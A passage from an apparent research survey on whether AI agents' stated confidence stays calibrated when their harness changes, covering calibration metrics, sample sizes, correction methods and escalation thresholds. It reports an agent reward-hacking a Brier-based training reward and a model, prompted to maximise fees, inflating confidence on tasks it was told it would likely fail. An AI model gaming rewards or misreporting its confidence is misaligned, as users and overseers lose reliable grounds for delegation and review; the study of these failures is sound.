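Only about a third of the 0.034 rise in the Brier score comes from miscalibration. The rest comes from the success rate being closer to 50%. Equal AUROCs would also be hard to demonstrate with 200 tasks, since each one is uncertain by roughly ±0.07.

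### Why ECE can mislead

In the example, the ECE and the gap agree because the agent is overconfident at every level. With real data, the ECE is often a poor basis for comparing harnesses, mainly because it adds up absolute distances, so random errors never cancel. If a perfectly calibrated agent gives the answers 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% equally often, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 0.11 with 45 runs (nine per bin) and about 0.03 with 445 runs. If harness A had 445 usable runs and harness B only 45, the agent would seem to lose its calibration under B although nothing had changed. The gap has no such bias. It is as likely to be too high as too low, and for a calibrated agent it averages zero.

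Using fewer bins reduces the bias but can hide real errors within a bin. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) analyzes a squared version of the measure and proves that its bias disappears in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of runs. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the best number of bins grows with the sample size. So no fixed number of bins is right for every experiment, and two studies that each use ten bins are not necessarily comparable.

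Different success rates distort the comparison even when the sample sizes are equal. Suppose a calibrated agent always answers 50% in one harness and 95% in another, with 100 runs in each. Random variation is greatest near 50%, so the expected ECE is about 0.04 in the first harness and 0.02 in the second. The distortion is larger for an agent that always answers 90% in both harnesses. Its ECE is about 0.40 if half of its runs succeed and close to zero if 90% do, so it can look well calibrated in one harness even though its answer is no more informative there.

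Lin and colleagues suggest a useful check, which is to simulate a calibrated agent with the same numbers of runs and the same bins. In their HotpotQA data, the ECE at the worst step was 2.3 times the ECE for all steps together. A simulated agent that was calibrated at every step had a median ratio of 2.2, so the observed ratio is not clear evidence of miscalibration at that step. The signed gap for each step is a better guide and needs far fewer runs.

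An agent's ECE in harness A, even if measured accurately, is a poor guide to its calibration in harness B. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty with ten answers each. A predictor that used only each question's difficulty and ignored the answers achieved an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. An agent could likewise score well in its old harness by basing its estimates only on task difficulty, and those estimates would stay the same if a new harness removed half its tools.

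### How many tasks the test needs

If stated confidence stays the same, only a change in the success rate can change the gap between the two, so Liu and Han's power calculations apply directly. With 45 tasks, a true difference of about 13 points would produce a statistically significant result in only half of experiments. With 447 tasks, a true difference of about 5 points would do so in four out of five.

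The smaller set is so weak because only tasks with different outcomes in the two harnesses provide evidence about which is better. Two runs disagree on about 14% of tasks, or six out of 45. If all six favour the same harness, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is $2 \times 0.5^6 = 0.03$, which is just significant. If the runs disagreed on only five tasks and all five favoured the same harness, the probability would be 0.06, which is not significant. Liu and Han calculate that, at this rate of disagreement, 45 tasks are too few to give an 80% chance of detecting even the largest possible difference.

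For other sizes, let $f$ be the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree and $\delta$ the true change. The standard error is $\sqrt{(f - \delta^2)/n}$ for $n$ tasks. Detecting the change four times in five requires it to be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,(f - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

| True change in the gap | Tasks needed if 14% of outcomes differ |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 100 |
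| 5 points | about 430 |
| 3 points | about 1,200 |
| 2 points | about 2,700 |

These are approximations for one run per harness, and exact tests need somewhat more tasks. The number of tasks needed also depends on the model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's outcomes varied less between runs, so Liu and Han estimate that 445 tasks could detect a difference of 3.7 points. The test needs about a sixth more tasks if the agent's confidence in a given task also varies between harnesses, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Showing that the harness affects two models differently takes about twice as many tasks, because the noise from both comparisons adds up.

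With 200 tasks, the design can detect a change of about 7 points. That is enough to catch a serious failure, but not to show reliably that any change is smaller than 5 points. The 90% interval would extend about 4.4 points either way, so it would fit within the 5-point margin only if the observed change were almost exactly zero. Rerunning tasks narrows the interval by averaging out random variation between runs, but it can't fully replace adding tasks, because the new harness may help on some tasks and hurt on others.

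### Rare harm

The same design works for risk estimates if the researcher defines harm in advance and records whether it occurs. The difficulty is that harm may never occur during the test. Suppose that the true probability of harm is $p$ in each run and that the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no harm in $n$ runs is

$$(1-p)^n$$

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5% and solve for $p$. Since $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$,

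$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful runs is about 1% after 300 runs without harm. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without harm, and 0.01% takes 30,000. A single harmful run among the 300 would raise the 1% bound to about 1.6%.

A test with no harmful runs can hardly distinguish between low risk estimates. If the true risk is 0.1% per run, 300 runs will all be harmless 74% of the time. If it is 0.5%, they will all be harmless 22% of the time, so an agent that states 0.1% and one that states 0.5% could both pass.

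The bound also assumes the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and harm depends mostly on the task, they provide little more information than 30 runs, for which the bound is 10%.

The bound holds only for the harness in which the runs took place. If A had 300 clean runs and B had none, the data give no bound for B, which may lack the approval step or backup that prevented failures in A. If the 300 clean runs were split equally between A and B, pooling them would give a bound of 1% for the average of the two, but only 2% for either harness alone. After an update that changes permissions or tools, the count of clean runs restarts at zero unless there is a separate reason to believe that the change doesn't affect the risk.

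## Can calibration be trained or corrected so that it carries over?

When an agent's estimates are poorly calibrated, a developer can change the question, correct the numbers afterwards, train the model to give better ones, or use a separate predictor. Each remedy can sharply reduce calibration error in the setting where researchers developed it, but there is much less evidence that the improvement lasts when the harness changes. Much of the improvement often comes from learning how often the agent succeeds in one setting, and a new harness can change that rate.

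### A prompt that asks for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues tried to improve calibration by changing the prompt. Their standard assessor estimated how likely a finished patch was to be correct. Telling it to search for bugs first lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. It also raised the cost per assessment from $0.23 to $0.52, because the assessor took 23 steps on average instead of 13.

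In one task, a patch for the book catalogue OpenLibrary had to make an identifier appear in search results, and it failed. The standard assessor rated the one-line addition as plausible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The assessor that looked for bugs identified another function that would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

The ECE can also fall without any such insight. GPT's assessor estimated a 73% chance of success on average when the real rate was 35%, so lowering every estimate by the same amount would improve calibration without showing which patches were bad. That seems to be what happened, since the new prompt lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that failed. The reductions were 5 and 18 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 8 and 16 points for Claude, which suggests the prompt helped these two models recognise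 bad patches. But neither difference was statistically significant.

Lowering confidence estimates uniformly helps only while the agent is overconfident. If a better harness raised GPT's success rate to 73% and its estimates stayed the same, those from the standard prompt would be right on average and those from the bug-finding prompt would be about 12 points too low. Kaddour and colleagues ran both prompts only in mini-SWE-agent, so their results can't show how either would work in other harnesses.

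### Platt scaling

For GPT, a correction applied to the standard estimates did better than the new prompt. Platt scaling takes a stated probability $s$ and replaces it with

$$p = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(s) + b\big)$$

where $\text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ and $\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$ turns the result back into a probability. One chooses $a$ and $b$ so that the corrected probabilities fit past outcomes as well as possible. Changing $b$ moves all the estimates up or down, and changing $a$ spreads them out or pulls them together. As long as $a$ is positive, the order of the estimates stays the same, so the correction doesn't affect AUROC.

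Kaddour and colleagues report that this lowered GPT's ECE to 0.01, but they probably measured it on the same tasks they used to fit the correction. GPT's AUROC was only 0.58, so the correction could do little except move every estimate close to the overall success rate. On 100 new tasks, chance variation in the success rate alone would typically put such estimates off by about 4 points, compared with the 1 point reported.

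A correction fitted at one success rate can fail at another. In an invented example, an agent states 90% confidence on half of its tasks and 60% on the other half. In harness A, it succeeds on 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. Platt scaling with $a = 0.77$ and $b = -1.70$ turns 90% into 50% and 60% into 20%, matching those success rates. If the agent states the same confidences in another harness, the correction still gives 50% and 20%, which will be wrong if its success rates differ there.

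| Harness | Success when it states 90% | Success when it states 60% | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, where the correction was fitted | 50% | 20% | +40 points | 0 |
| B, with better tools | 70% | 40% | +20 points | −20 points |
| C, with worse tools | 30% | 10% | +55 points | +15 points |

In B, the correction turns 20 points of overconfidence into 20 points of underconfidence. In C, the corrected estimates are still too high, but by much less than the original ones.

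If stated confidence stays the same when the harness changes, the corrected estimates are off on average by the change in the success rate. The correction is then worse than no correction only if the new harness raises success by more than half of the original gap. For GPT-5.2-Codex, which was overconfident by 38 points, that means a rise of more than 19 points. Liu and Han found differences of only a few points for most swaps between mature coding harnesses, so a correction could easily still help after one of those swaps.

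A correction fitted with one set of tools would not carry over to every other set. Replacing a local copy of Wikipedia with a web search service raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 41 points. If the model reported the same confidence with both, a correction fitted with the local copy would make it underconfident by about 41 points on the web. Without the correction, it could be overconfident there by at most 24 points.

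Outcomes from the new harness can repair much of the damage. A standard adjustment, which Cao (2026) describes in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, multiplies the odds of each estimate by

$$r = \frac{\pi_B/(1-\pi_B)}{\pi_A/(1-\pi_A)}$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the success rates in the two harnesses. In the example they are 35% and 55%, so $r = 2.27$. The adjustment turns 50% into 69% and 20% into 36%, close to the true 70% and 40%. But the developer has to know $\pi_B$, and 50 trial runs measure it only to within about 14 points. The adjustment also assumes that successful runs receive the same mix of confidence estimates as before, and failed runs too. It would be less accurate if the new harness made only the hard tasks harder.

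Temperature scaling, a simpler correction, uses the same formula with $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$ for a "temperature" $T$. When $T$ is above 1, it pulls every estimate toward 50% but never past it, so it can't calibrate an agent that is usually both confident and wrong. Xuan and colleagues tried a fixed temperature of 1.5 on Qwen2.5-3B, and its ECE on the general-knowledge questions in NQ fell only from 0.528 to 0.500. Fitting the temperature to data may not be enough either. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on HLE, a set of extremely hard questions, a fitted temperature still left the ECE of an estimate based on token probabilities at 0.436, down from 0.686.

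### Rewarding accurate confidence

Xuan and colleagues also trained the agents themselves, using reinforcement learning that rewards both a right answer and accurate confidence. Let $z = 1$ if the answer is right and $z = 0$ if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. Their first reward subtracts a Brier penalty:

$$R = z - \lambda (q - z)^2$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$, as an earlier method for single answers did, gives the plain Brier reward. On NQ, Qwen2.5-3B trained with this reward had an ECE of 0.091, compared with 0.528 after ordinary search training, but its accuracy was only 22.3%, compared with 43.1%.

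The problem appears when $q = 0$. A right answer then earns $1 - 1 = 0$ and a wrong answer also earns 0, so an agent that states 0% gets no extra reward for being right. The reward can also push an overconfident agent toward stating 0%. If the agent always states 100% and is right with probability $p$, it earns 1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one, an average of $2p - 1$. This is negative when $p$ is below 50%, so the agent would earn more by giving a bad answer with 0% confidence. It would earn even more, an average of $p^2$, by trying and stating the true probability, but training evidently doesn't always produce that behavior.

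Xuan and colleagues call the result reward hacking, and its extent can be estimated from their figures. If an agent states only 0% or 100% confidence, its ECE and Brier score both equal the share of answers it misjudges. The two scores were identical on all three question sets. On NQ, these scores and the AUROC of 0.941 are consistent with an agent that stated 0% on about 69% of the questions and got almost all of them wrong, and stated 100% on the other 31% and got 71% of those right.

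Results from the larger Qwen2.5-7B support this explanation. With ordinary search training, it answered 61% of the NQ questions correctly, so attempting them raised its expected reward even at 100% confidence. The plain Brier reward did not reduce its accuracy on NQ. On SimpleQA-verified, however, its accuracy was only 41% with ordinary training and 24% with the Brier reward.

The second reward removes the tie:

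$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\big(1 - (1-q)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0, whatever the agent states. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ determine how much confidence matters. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero shows that the best answer is

$$q = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2 (1-p)}$$

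which equals $p$ only if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. If the penalty constant were twice as large as the other, an agent with a 50% chance of being right would do best to state 33%.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-3B reached 45.5% accuracy on NQ with an ECE of 0.303. On SimpleQA-verified, which it was not trained on, its ECE was 0.192, compared with 0.610 after ordinary search training. These are large improvements with no loss of accuracy, but the model is still poorly calibrated on NQ, where its confidence differs from its accuracy by about 30 points on average. Keeping the first formula and reducing $\lambda$ to 1/3 worked almost as well for this model.

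### From a local search engine to the web

Xuan and colleagues then connected the trained agents to the live web search service without training them further. All three models had almost the same accuracy as the versions without calibration training, and Xuan and colleagues report that the trained models were better calibrated.

This is better evidence of transfer than there is for any prompt or correction described so far, because the model's weights stayed fixed while the search engine changed. But nothing else changed, and a new harness might also use a different system prompt, trim the history differently or ask for confidence in another format. The web service also made the test easier, because accuracy was higher with it, which left little room for overconfidence.

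The study does not show that calibration transfers between different kinds of tool. Xuan and colleagues also report better calibration for agents that solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The ECE fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024, from 0.69 to 0.52 on AIME 2025 and from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500. But they trained those agents separately, so an agent that learned to state its confidence while searching might be no better calibrated than before when it writes code.

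### Training against the final outcome

The search agents gave one confidence estimate for each answer. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) instead trained agents to state, at every step, the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the household tasks in ALFWorld. In each round of training, the agent attempted a task six times. If $Y$ is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, every confidence estimate $c$ in that attempt earned

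$$1 - (c - Y)^2$$

in addition to the reward for success. Like the Brier score, this favours an honest estimate.

Four variants of this method lowered the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while a control without the confidence reward stayed at 0.43. The success rate remained at about 20% in every case, so calibration improved without hurting performance. That is somewhat surprising, because in the simplest variant, as in Xuan and colleagues' plain Brier reward, a success and a failure earn the same total at 0% confidence.

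Much of the improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Its mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Stating 5.7% confidence at every step would by itself bring the ECE close to zero.

The base rate depends on the harness. Suppose 20% of attempts succeed, a successful attempt takes 12 steps, and a failed one continues until the step limit. With a limit of 50 steps, 5.7% of steps belong to successful attempts. With a limit of 25, the share is 10.7%, although the agent solves the same tasks. An agent that had learned the first figure would be too pessimistic in the second harness.

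Training also improved the ranking, raising AUROC for the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

To find out what the agent had learned, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. If the agent could tell when an attempt was going wrong, it should have given the failed attempts lower confidence. For the first three steps, this within-task AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, and paired comparisons showed no improvement. Training had made the agent better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail.

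The results were more encouraging in the text game TextWorld, where the within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps. Hathidara describes this as transfer to a second environment, but the experiment trained an agent in TextWorld from the start. It shows that the method works in more than one environment. A transfer test would move an agent trained in ALFWorld to TextWorld without updating its weights.

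An agent that can recognize hard tasks might still rank tasks well in a new harness. In Liu and Han's study, swapping the harness reversed about as many outcomes as rerunning the tasks, so the hard tasks probably remained hard. But the agent could not detect that a missing tool had made all the tasks harder unless something in its context revealed this.

### Predicting success from the whole run

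A developer can also ignore what the agent states and estimate its chance of success from a record of the run. Zhang and colleagues' method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, uses the probabilities that the model assigned to each token it wrote. It condenses them into 48 numbers, which measure how these probabilities change between steps, how much they fluctuate within a step, how high they are at the beginning and end, and how long the run and its steps are. If $x$ is the list of these numbers, the estimated probability of success is

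$$C = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from past runs with known outcomes. This is essentially Platt scaling with 48 inputs in place of the agent's one answer. It requires token probabilities, which not every provider makes available.

On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, a version of the predictor that drops uninformative inputs reduced the ECE from 0.454 for stated confidence to 0.102 and raised the AUROC from 0.593 to 0.706. On HLE, the ECE fell from 0.656 to 0.031, but the AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. The predictor had mainly learned that the agent usually fails on HLE.

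Zhang and colleagues claim that the method transfers "across domains without retraining". To test this, they fitted it on one set of questions and applied it unchanged to another.

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE | ECE if fitted on the second set | AUROC | AUROC if fitted on the second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
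| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven sets together | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

(SimpleQA and HotpotQA contain factual questions, MMLU-Pro contains academic ones, and GAIA consists of tasks for a general assistant with tools.)

The method transferred well between the two sets of factual questions. On GAIA, the predictor fitted on seven other sets was better calibrated than one fitted on GAIA's own 165 tasks, though it ranked runs less well. On HLE, a predictor fitted on MMLU-Pro ranked runs as well as one fitted on HLE, as measured by AUROC, but its ECE was sixteen times as high. Most likely the agent succeeds far more often on MMLU-Pro, so the predictor's estimates were too high for HLE, which is much harder.

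All four tests changed the questions but kept the harness the same. Zhang and colleagues found gains in both smolagents and OAgents, but this shows only that developers can fit a useful predictor in either harness. It doesn't show whether a predictor fitted in one still works in the other, which a developer who switches needs to know.

### A predictor in a harness it has never seen

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of that question. It aims to make benchmarks cheaper by stopping each run as soon as the outcome is clear. Its predictor uses the text of the agent's actions, the feedback from its tools, and counts of events such as edits, errors and repeated actions. One statistical model estimates the probability of success and another estimates the probability of failure. Platt scaling adjusts both estimates, and the run stops when either probability reaches a set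 threshold.

They had runs on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, from 37 combinations of model and harness. The harnesses included Claude Code, Codex, OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent. For each combination, they trained the predictor twice, once without any runs by the same model and once without any runs in the same harness. The table gives the results for a threshold of 85%.

| | Unseen model | Unseen harness |
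|---|---|---|
| Predicted successes that were correct | 81.8% | 69.0% |
| Predicted failures that were correct | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| Share of runs with a predicted success | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| Share of runs with a predicted failure | 26.8% | 11.2% |

When the harness was new, predictions of success with at least 85% confidence were right only 69% of the time, so the predictor was overconfident in these cases by at least 16 percentage points, despite Platt scaling. Its predictions of failure remained reliable, but it made fewer than half as many. Shi and colleagues suggest that a new harness disturbs the patterns the predictor relies on more than a new model does, because the harness determines the order and rhythm of actions and feedback.

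The comparison is imperfect because removing a harness and removing a model can take away different amounts of training data. There were also only a few hundred runs with predicted successes, many of them repeated attempts at the same tasks. At a threshold of 90%, the difference was smaller (83% correct against 77%) and based on even fewer runs. But the direction is the same at every threshold, which suggests that an outside predictor, like a correction to stated confidence, needs new outcomes after the harness changes.

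An average over many agents can hide a large error for one of them. Cao checked for this by applying the same kind of predictor to ten models' attempts at SWE-bench Verified. For each of the 45 pairs of models, Cao trained a predictor on the other eight and applied it to both members of the pair, so that differences in training couldn't explain a difference between the two. Cao then measured the gap for each member, which is the predictor's confidence minus the share of its predictions that came true, after the odds adjustment for each model's success rate. The median difference between the two gaps was 1.8 points for predicted successes and 3.9 points for predicted failures, both below the 5-point criterion Cao had set in advance.

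Two larger errors persisted. The predictor's confidence was about 14 points too high when it predicted success for GPT-5-mini and about 11 points too high when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. Both errors remained when Cao changed which other models were in the training data, split the tasks in half or moved the threshold. But these checks all reuse the same attempts by the two models, and Cao chose these two cases from 20 combinations because their errors were large, so the true errors may be somewhat smaller.

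Neither error replicated on Terminal-Bench, but the test was weak. For GPT-5-mini, the predictor's confidence was never high enough to count as a prediction of success, so there were no such predictions to assess. For Claude Opus 4.6, it predicted failure 45 times and was overconfident by 6 points (interval −11 to +26).

Cao's audit mainly varied the model, and the Terminal-Bench part used a single harness, so it can't show how often a new harness would cause errors of this size. It does show how much knowing the new agent's success rate can improve calibration. Before the odds adjustment, predictions of success tended to be more overconfident for models that succeeded less often. The adjustment reduced the overall gap for predicted failures from 10.6 to 4.2 points, but GPT-5-mini's gap for predicted successes fell only from 18.6 to 14.2 points. Cao calculated the adjustment from the models'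 actual outcomes, and a developer who has just changed the harness doesn't yet have outcomes for the new setup.

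## How much can a safety decision rest on a stated estimate?

In an invented example, a team lets a coding agent merge its own repairs whenever it states more than 80% confidence, and sends the rest to a person. In the old harness, 10 of every 100 accepted repairs fail. After an update, 30 of every 100 fail, but the agent's stated confidence looks the same as before and still averages 90%, so the team can't detect the change from the agent's reports.

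How much this matters depends on what an error costs. DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold for such a rule. Let $c_\ell$ be the cost of asking a person and $c_w$ the cost of an error that gets through. Acting with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_w$, so it is cheaper than asking when $p$ is above

$$\tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

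A threshold of 80% is therefore right if an error costs five times as much as a review. At that ratio, the 10 failures in the old harness cost as much as 50 reviews, and the 30 in the new one cost as much as 150. Compared with reviewing all 100 repairs, the rule used to halve the team's costs and now raises them by half.

The formula assumes that the estimates are calibrated. If every estimate is too high by $\mu$, a threshold of $\tau^*$ is effectively a threshold of $\tau^* - \mu$. With $\mu$ at 20 points, the team would accept any repair with more than a 60% chance of success. Raising the threshold would hardly help, because even a stated 100% would mean only an 80% chance.

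### What ranking can do without a valid threshold

The team can still use the order of the estimates to choose which repairs to review. Suppose it has time for 50 of the 100 accepted repairs, and the half with the lower confidence contains 22 of the 30 failures. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.67. Reviewing that half finds those 22 failures, while reviewing a random half would find 15 on average. But 8 of the other 50 repairs also fail, and the team can't learn from the ranking how many failures remain or how far down the list it can safely stop.

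That AUROC is also slightly higher than any that Kaddour and colleagues measured for whole software repairs, so the real benefit could be smaller.

When a model's confidence only weakly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, even a valid threshold discards many correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that answered 25% of factual questions wrongly and had an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate among the remaining answers to 5%, they had to withhold the model's least confident answers, including 52% of its correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, the model still lost about 28% of its correct answers. The loss fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which is higher than any method they know of achieves on such questions.

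### The case for using estimates

Getting an estimate from an agent takes little more than one extra question. The estimate is available before the agent acts, when there is no result to check, and it works for tasks that nobody has written a test for. The agent has to make some judgment of this kind anyway, since each time it runs a command, it has in effect decided not to search for more information or ask a person first.

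Yona and colleagues argue that tools make these judgments more important. A search engine solves what they call the storage problem, because the model no longer has to store every fact. But it leaves a control problem, because the model must still decide when to search and whether to accept a result that contradicts what it has learned. A model that has no measure of its own uncertainty will look up facts it has already learned and fail to look up ones it hasn't. The harness then has to rely on crude rules, such as always searching for certain types of question.

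One proposal is that models should aim for "faithful uncertainty", meaning that the confidence a model expresses matches its intrinsic confidence, which is roughly how likely it is to give the same answer if asked again. This should be easier than knowing which answers are true, since it only requires the model's words to match its own state.

For the same reason, faithful uncertainty isn't enough for the team's 80% rule. A model that would write the same faulty patch ten times out of ten is faithful when it reports high confidence. If an update removes the test runner, more patches may fail even though the model is as consistent as before, and its confidence would then be just as faithful but less calibrated. Yona and colleagues accept that a faithful model will still make confident mistakes. Their paper is mainly about factual questions answered without tools, and its discussion of agents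 is an argument with no experiment.

Estimates can also be useful if the team watches how they change. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a system in which an agent with low confidence can decline to act and give a reason, such as insufficient evidence, and the software then refers the case to a person. If agents decline too often, the cause may be a missing tool or a badly set limit on what they may do alone. A sudden rise in how often they decline after an update would be worth investigating, even if nobody had checked whether the estimates were calibrated. But a steady rate would prove little, since the agent in the opening example doesn't lower its estimates at all.

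### Confidence and the decision to ask for help

Instead of applying a threshold itself, the team could let the agent decide when to ask. DiSorbo and Ju's experiments suggest that the agent would still apply a threshold, but a hidden one. The researchers asked eight models to make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then to choose between going ahead with the prediction and referring the case to a person. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that type, so the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model would refer half of its cases.

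This level was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100%, so by this estimate the model would refer most cases even if the rule were always right. Replacing a model with a smaller one from the same family could therefore change how many cases reach a person, without any change in policy.

DiSorbo and Ju also inferred how accurate the models believed themselves to be from how often the models asked for help when they weren't given the accuracy figure. These inferred beliefs were too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred belief of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its inferred belief was up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some content moderation decisions. Since the models never stated a probability, the results are only indirect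 evidence about stated confidence.

After fine-tuning on worked examples that compared expected costs, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in almost every case when it was given an accuracy figure, including on a dataset it had not trained on. Without the figure, it was right about 84% of the time and invented accuracy values, so the training had taught it how to apply an estimate but not how to produce one. If a harness gave such a model a success rate measured before an update, the model would presumably apply the outdated number just as reliably.

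Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested how a model responds to a statement of confidence in its own reasoning. They interrupted the model's reasoning about a question just before it committed to an action and inserted one first-person sentence stating that it did or did not feel confident in its answer. The model could then continue reasoning, answer directly or call a tool.

Nine open-weight models attempted two sets of questions. In all 18 pairings of model and question set, the model called the tool more often after an inserted sentence expressing doubt than after one expressing confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. In two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points. Stopping and restarting a model without inserting anything had almost no effect.

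The changes in tool use had little to do with whether the model needed help. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a change as appropriate if the model switched to the tool on a question it had got wrong unaided, or switched to answering directly on one it had got right. By this measure, a median of 42% of changes were appropriate, about 2 percentage points more than if the model had made the same number of changes on randomly chosen questions.

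That comparison needs some care because the inserted sentences were unrelated to the model's ability, so a model that always obeyed them would do no better than chance. None of the models always obeyed, so they could have followed only the correct sentences, but they did little to separate these from the incorrect ones. Accurate statements of confidence might still improve their decisions. The tool calls also never ran, and both tasks were question answering.

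Text about confidence can change what an agent does next, which is the main lesson for harness design. Some harnesses keep an agent's earlier estimates in its history, while others may remove them when they summarise the conversation. Either choice could plausibly change how often the agent asks for help, but this is an inference, because the experimenters wrote the sentences about confidence themselves instead of using the model's own estimates. Even a neutral sentence, which said only that the model had arrived at this answer, lowered Qwen3-32B's tool use by 31 points on one task, although it usually had little effect.

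### When an agent gains from being believed

Everything so far assumes that the agent tries to report its chances correctly. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, ask what happens if it benefits from reporting high confidence. In their game, a user and an agent play two rounds. Each round has a task, and the agent privately learns whether its chance of success is 85% (an easy task) or 15% (a hard one). It then reports one of these two numbers.

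The user can do the task herself, which always works and gives her a net gain of 0.50. Or she can delegate it for a fee of 0.10 and gain 1 if the agent succeeds. Delegating is better if the chance of success is above 60%, so she wants to delegate only easy tasks. The agent earns the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails.

An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most fees over both rounds. The user doesn't know which kind she is dealing with, or how often it gets easy tasks. She learns from its results, but only when she delegates.

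An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating. Honest reporting by the strategic agent can't be part of an equilibrium if the reports affect its pay. Suppose the user believes that every report is honest. She then takes a report of 85% to mean that the task is easy, and because 15% of easy tasks fail anyway, she attributes any failure to bad luck. An agent with a hard task therefore gains by reporting 85%, because it collects the fee and loses no trust if it fails.

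If one failure could make the user stop trusting the agent, and the agent values the second fee enough, then in equilibrium it exaggerates about hard tasks only some of the time. The more the user trusts the agent, the more exaggeration it can get away with.

The researchers then had the model gpt-oss-120b play the agent's first round. They told the model its true chance of success, so a false report could not come from misjudging its own ability. It reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and on 56% of hard ones, which it had been told it would probably fail.

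This doesn't show that deployed agents exaggerate in this way. The test used only one model, and the prompt told it that it was a strategic agent, that its report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its fees. Arghal and colleagues treat the second round as standing in for the whole future, but their equilibrium results cover only two rounds. An agent that expects to work for the same user for months has more to lose from exaggerating.

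In a further test, the model judged its own chances on 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions. It answered them both when simply asked for its confidence and as part of the game, many of them more than once.

| Measure | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Gap | +9.6 points | +19.2 points |
| Mean confidence when right, minus when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
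| Accuracy when stated confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The last row closely resembles the team's problem with its 80% rule. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, mean confidence was 98% in both conditions, but the share of wrong answers rose from 13% to 26%. Anyone who accepted those answers would have accepted twice the proportion of errors without seeing any difference in the reported confidence.

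Incentives to exaggerate explain only part of the increase in the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Confidence rose by less than 4 points while accuracy fell by about 6, so most of the increase came from worse answers. Arghal and colleagues tried shorter prompts and other variations but could not find out why accuracy fell.

A sceptical user would recover only part of what she loses to a strategic agent. The researchers apply the 56% figure to their model and calculate that a user who believes every report loses 68% of what she would gain by delegating to an honest agent. About 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the agent exaggerates, because she could no longer tell from a high report which tasks are easy.

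### Could a harness change what an agent reports?

This suggests that a harness may change an agent's reports by changing what they trigger. If an update starts sending every low confidence estimate to a person, a model whose training rewarded it for finishing tasks alone might state higher confidence for the same work. If low estimates gave the model more time or another attempt, it might state lower confidence. No published study seems to have tested either case in a working harness.

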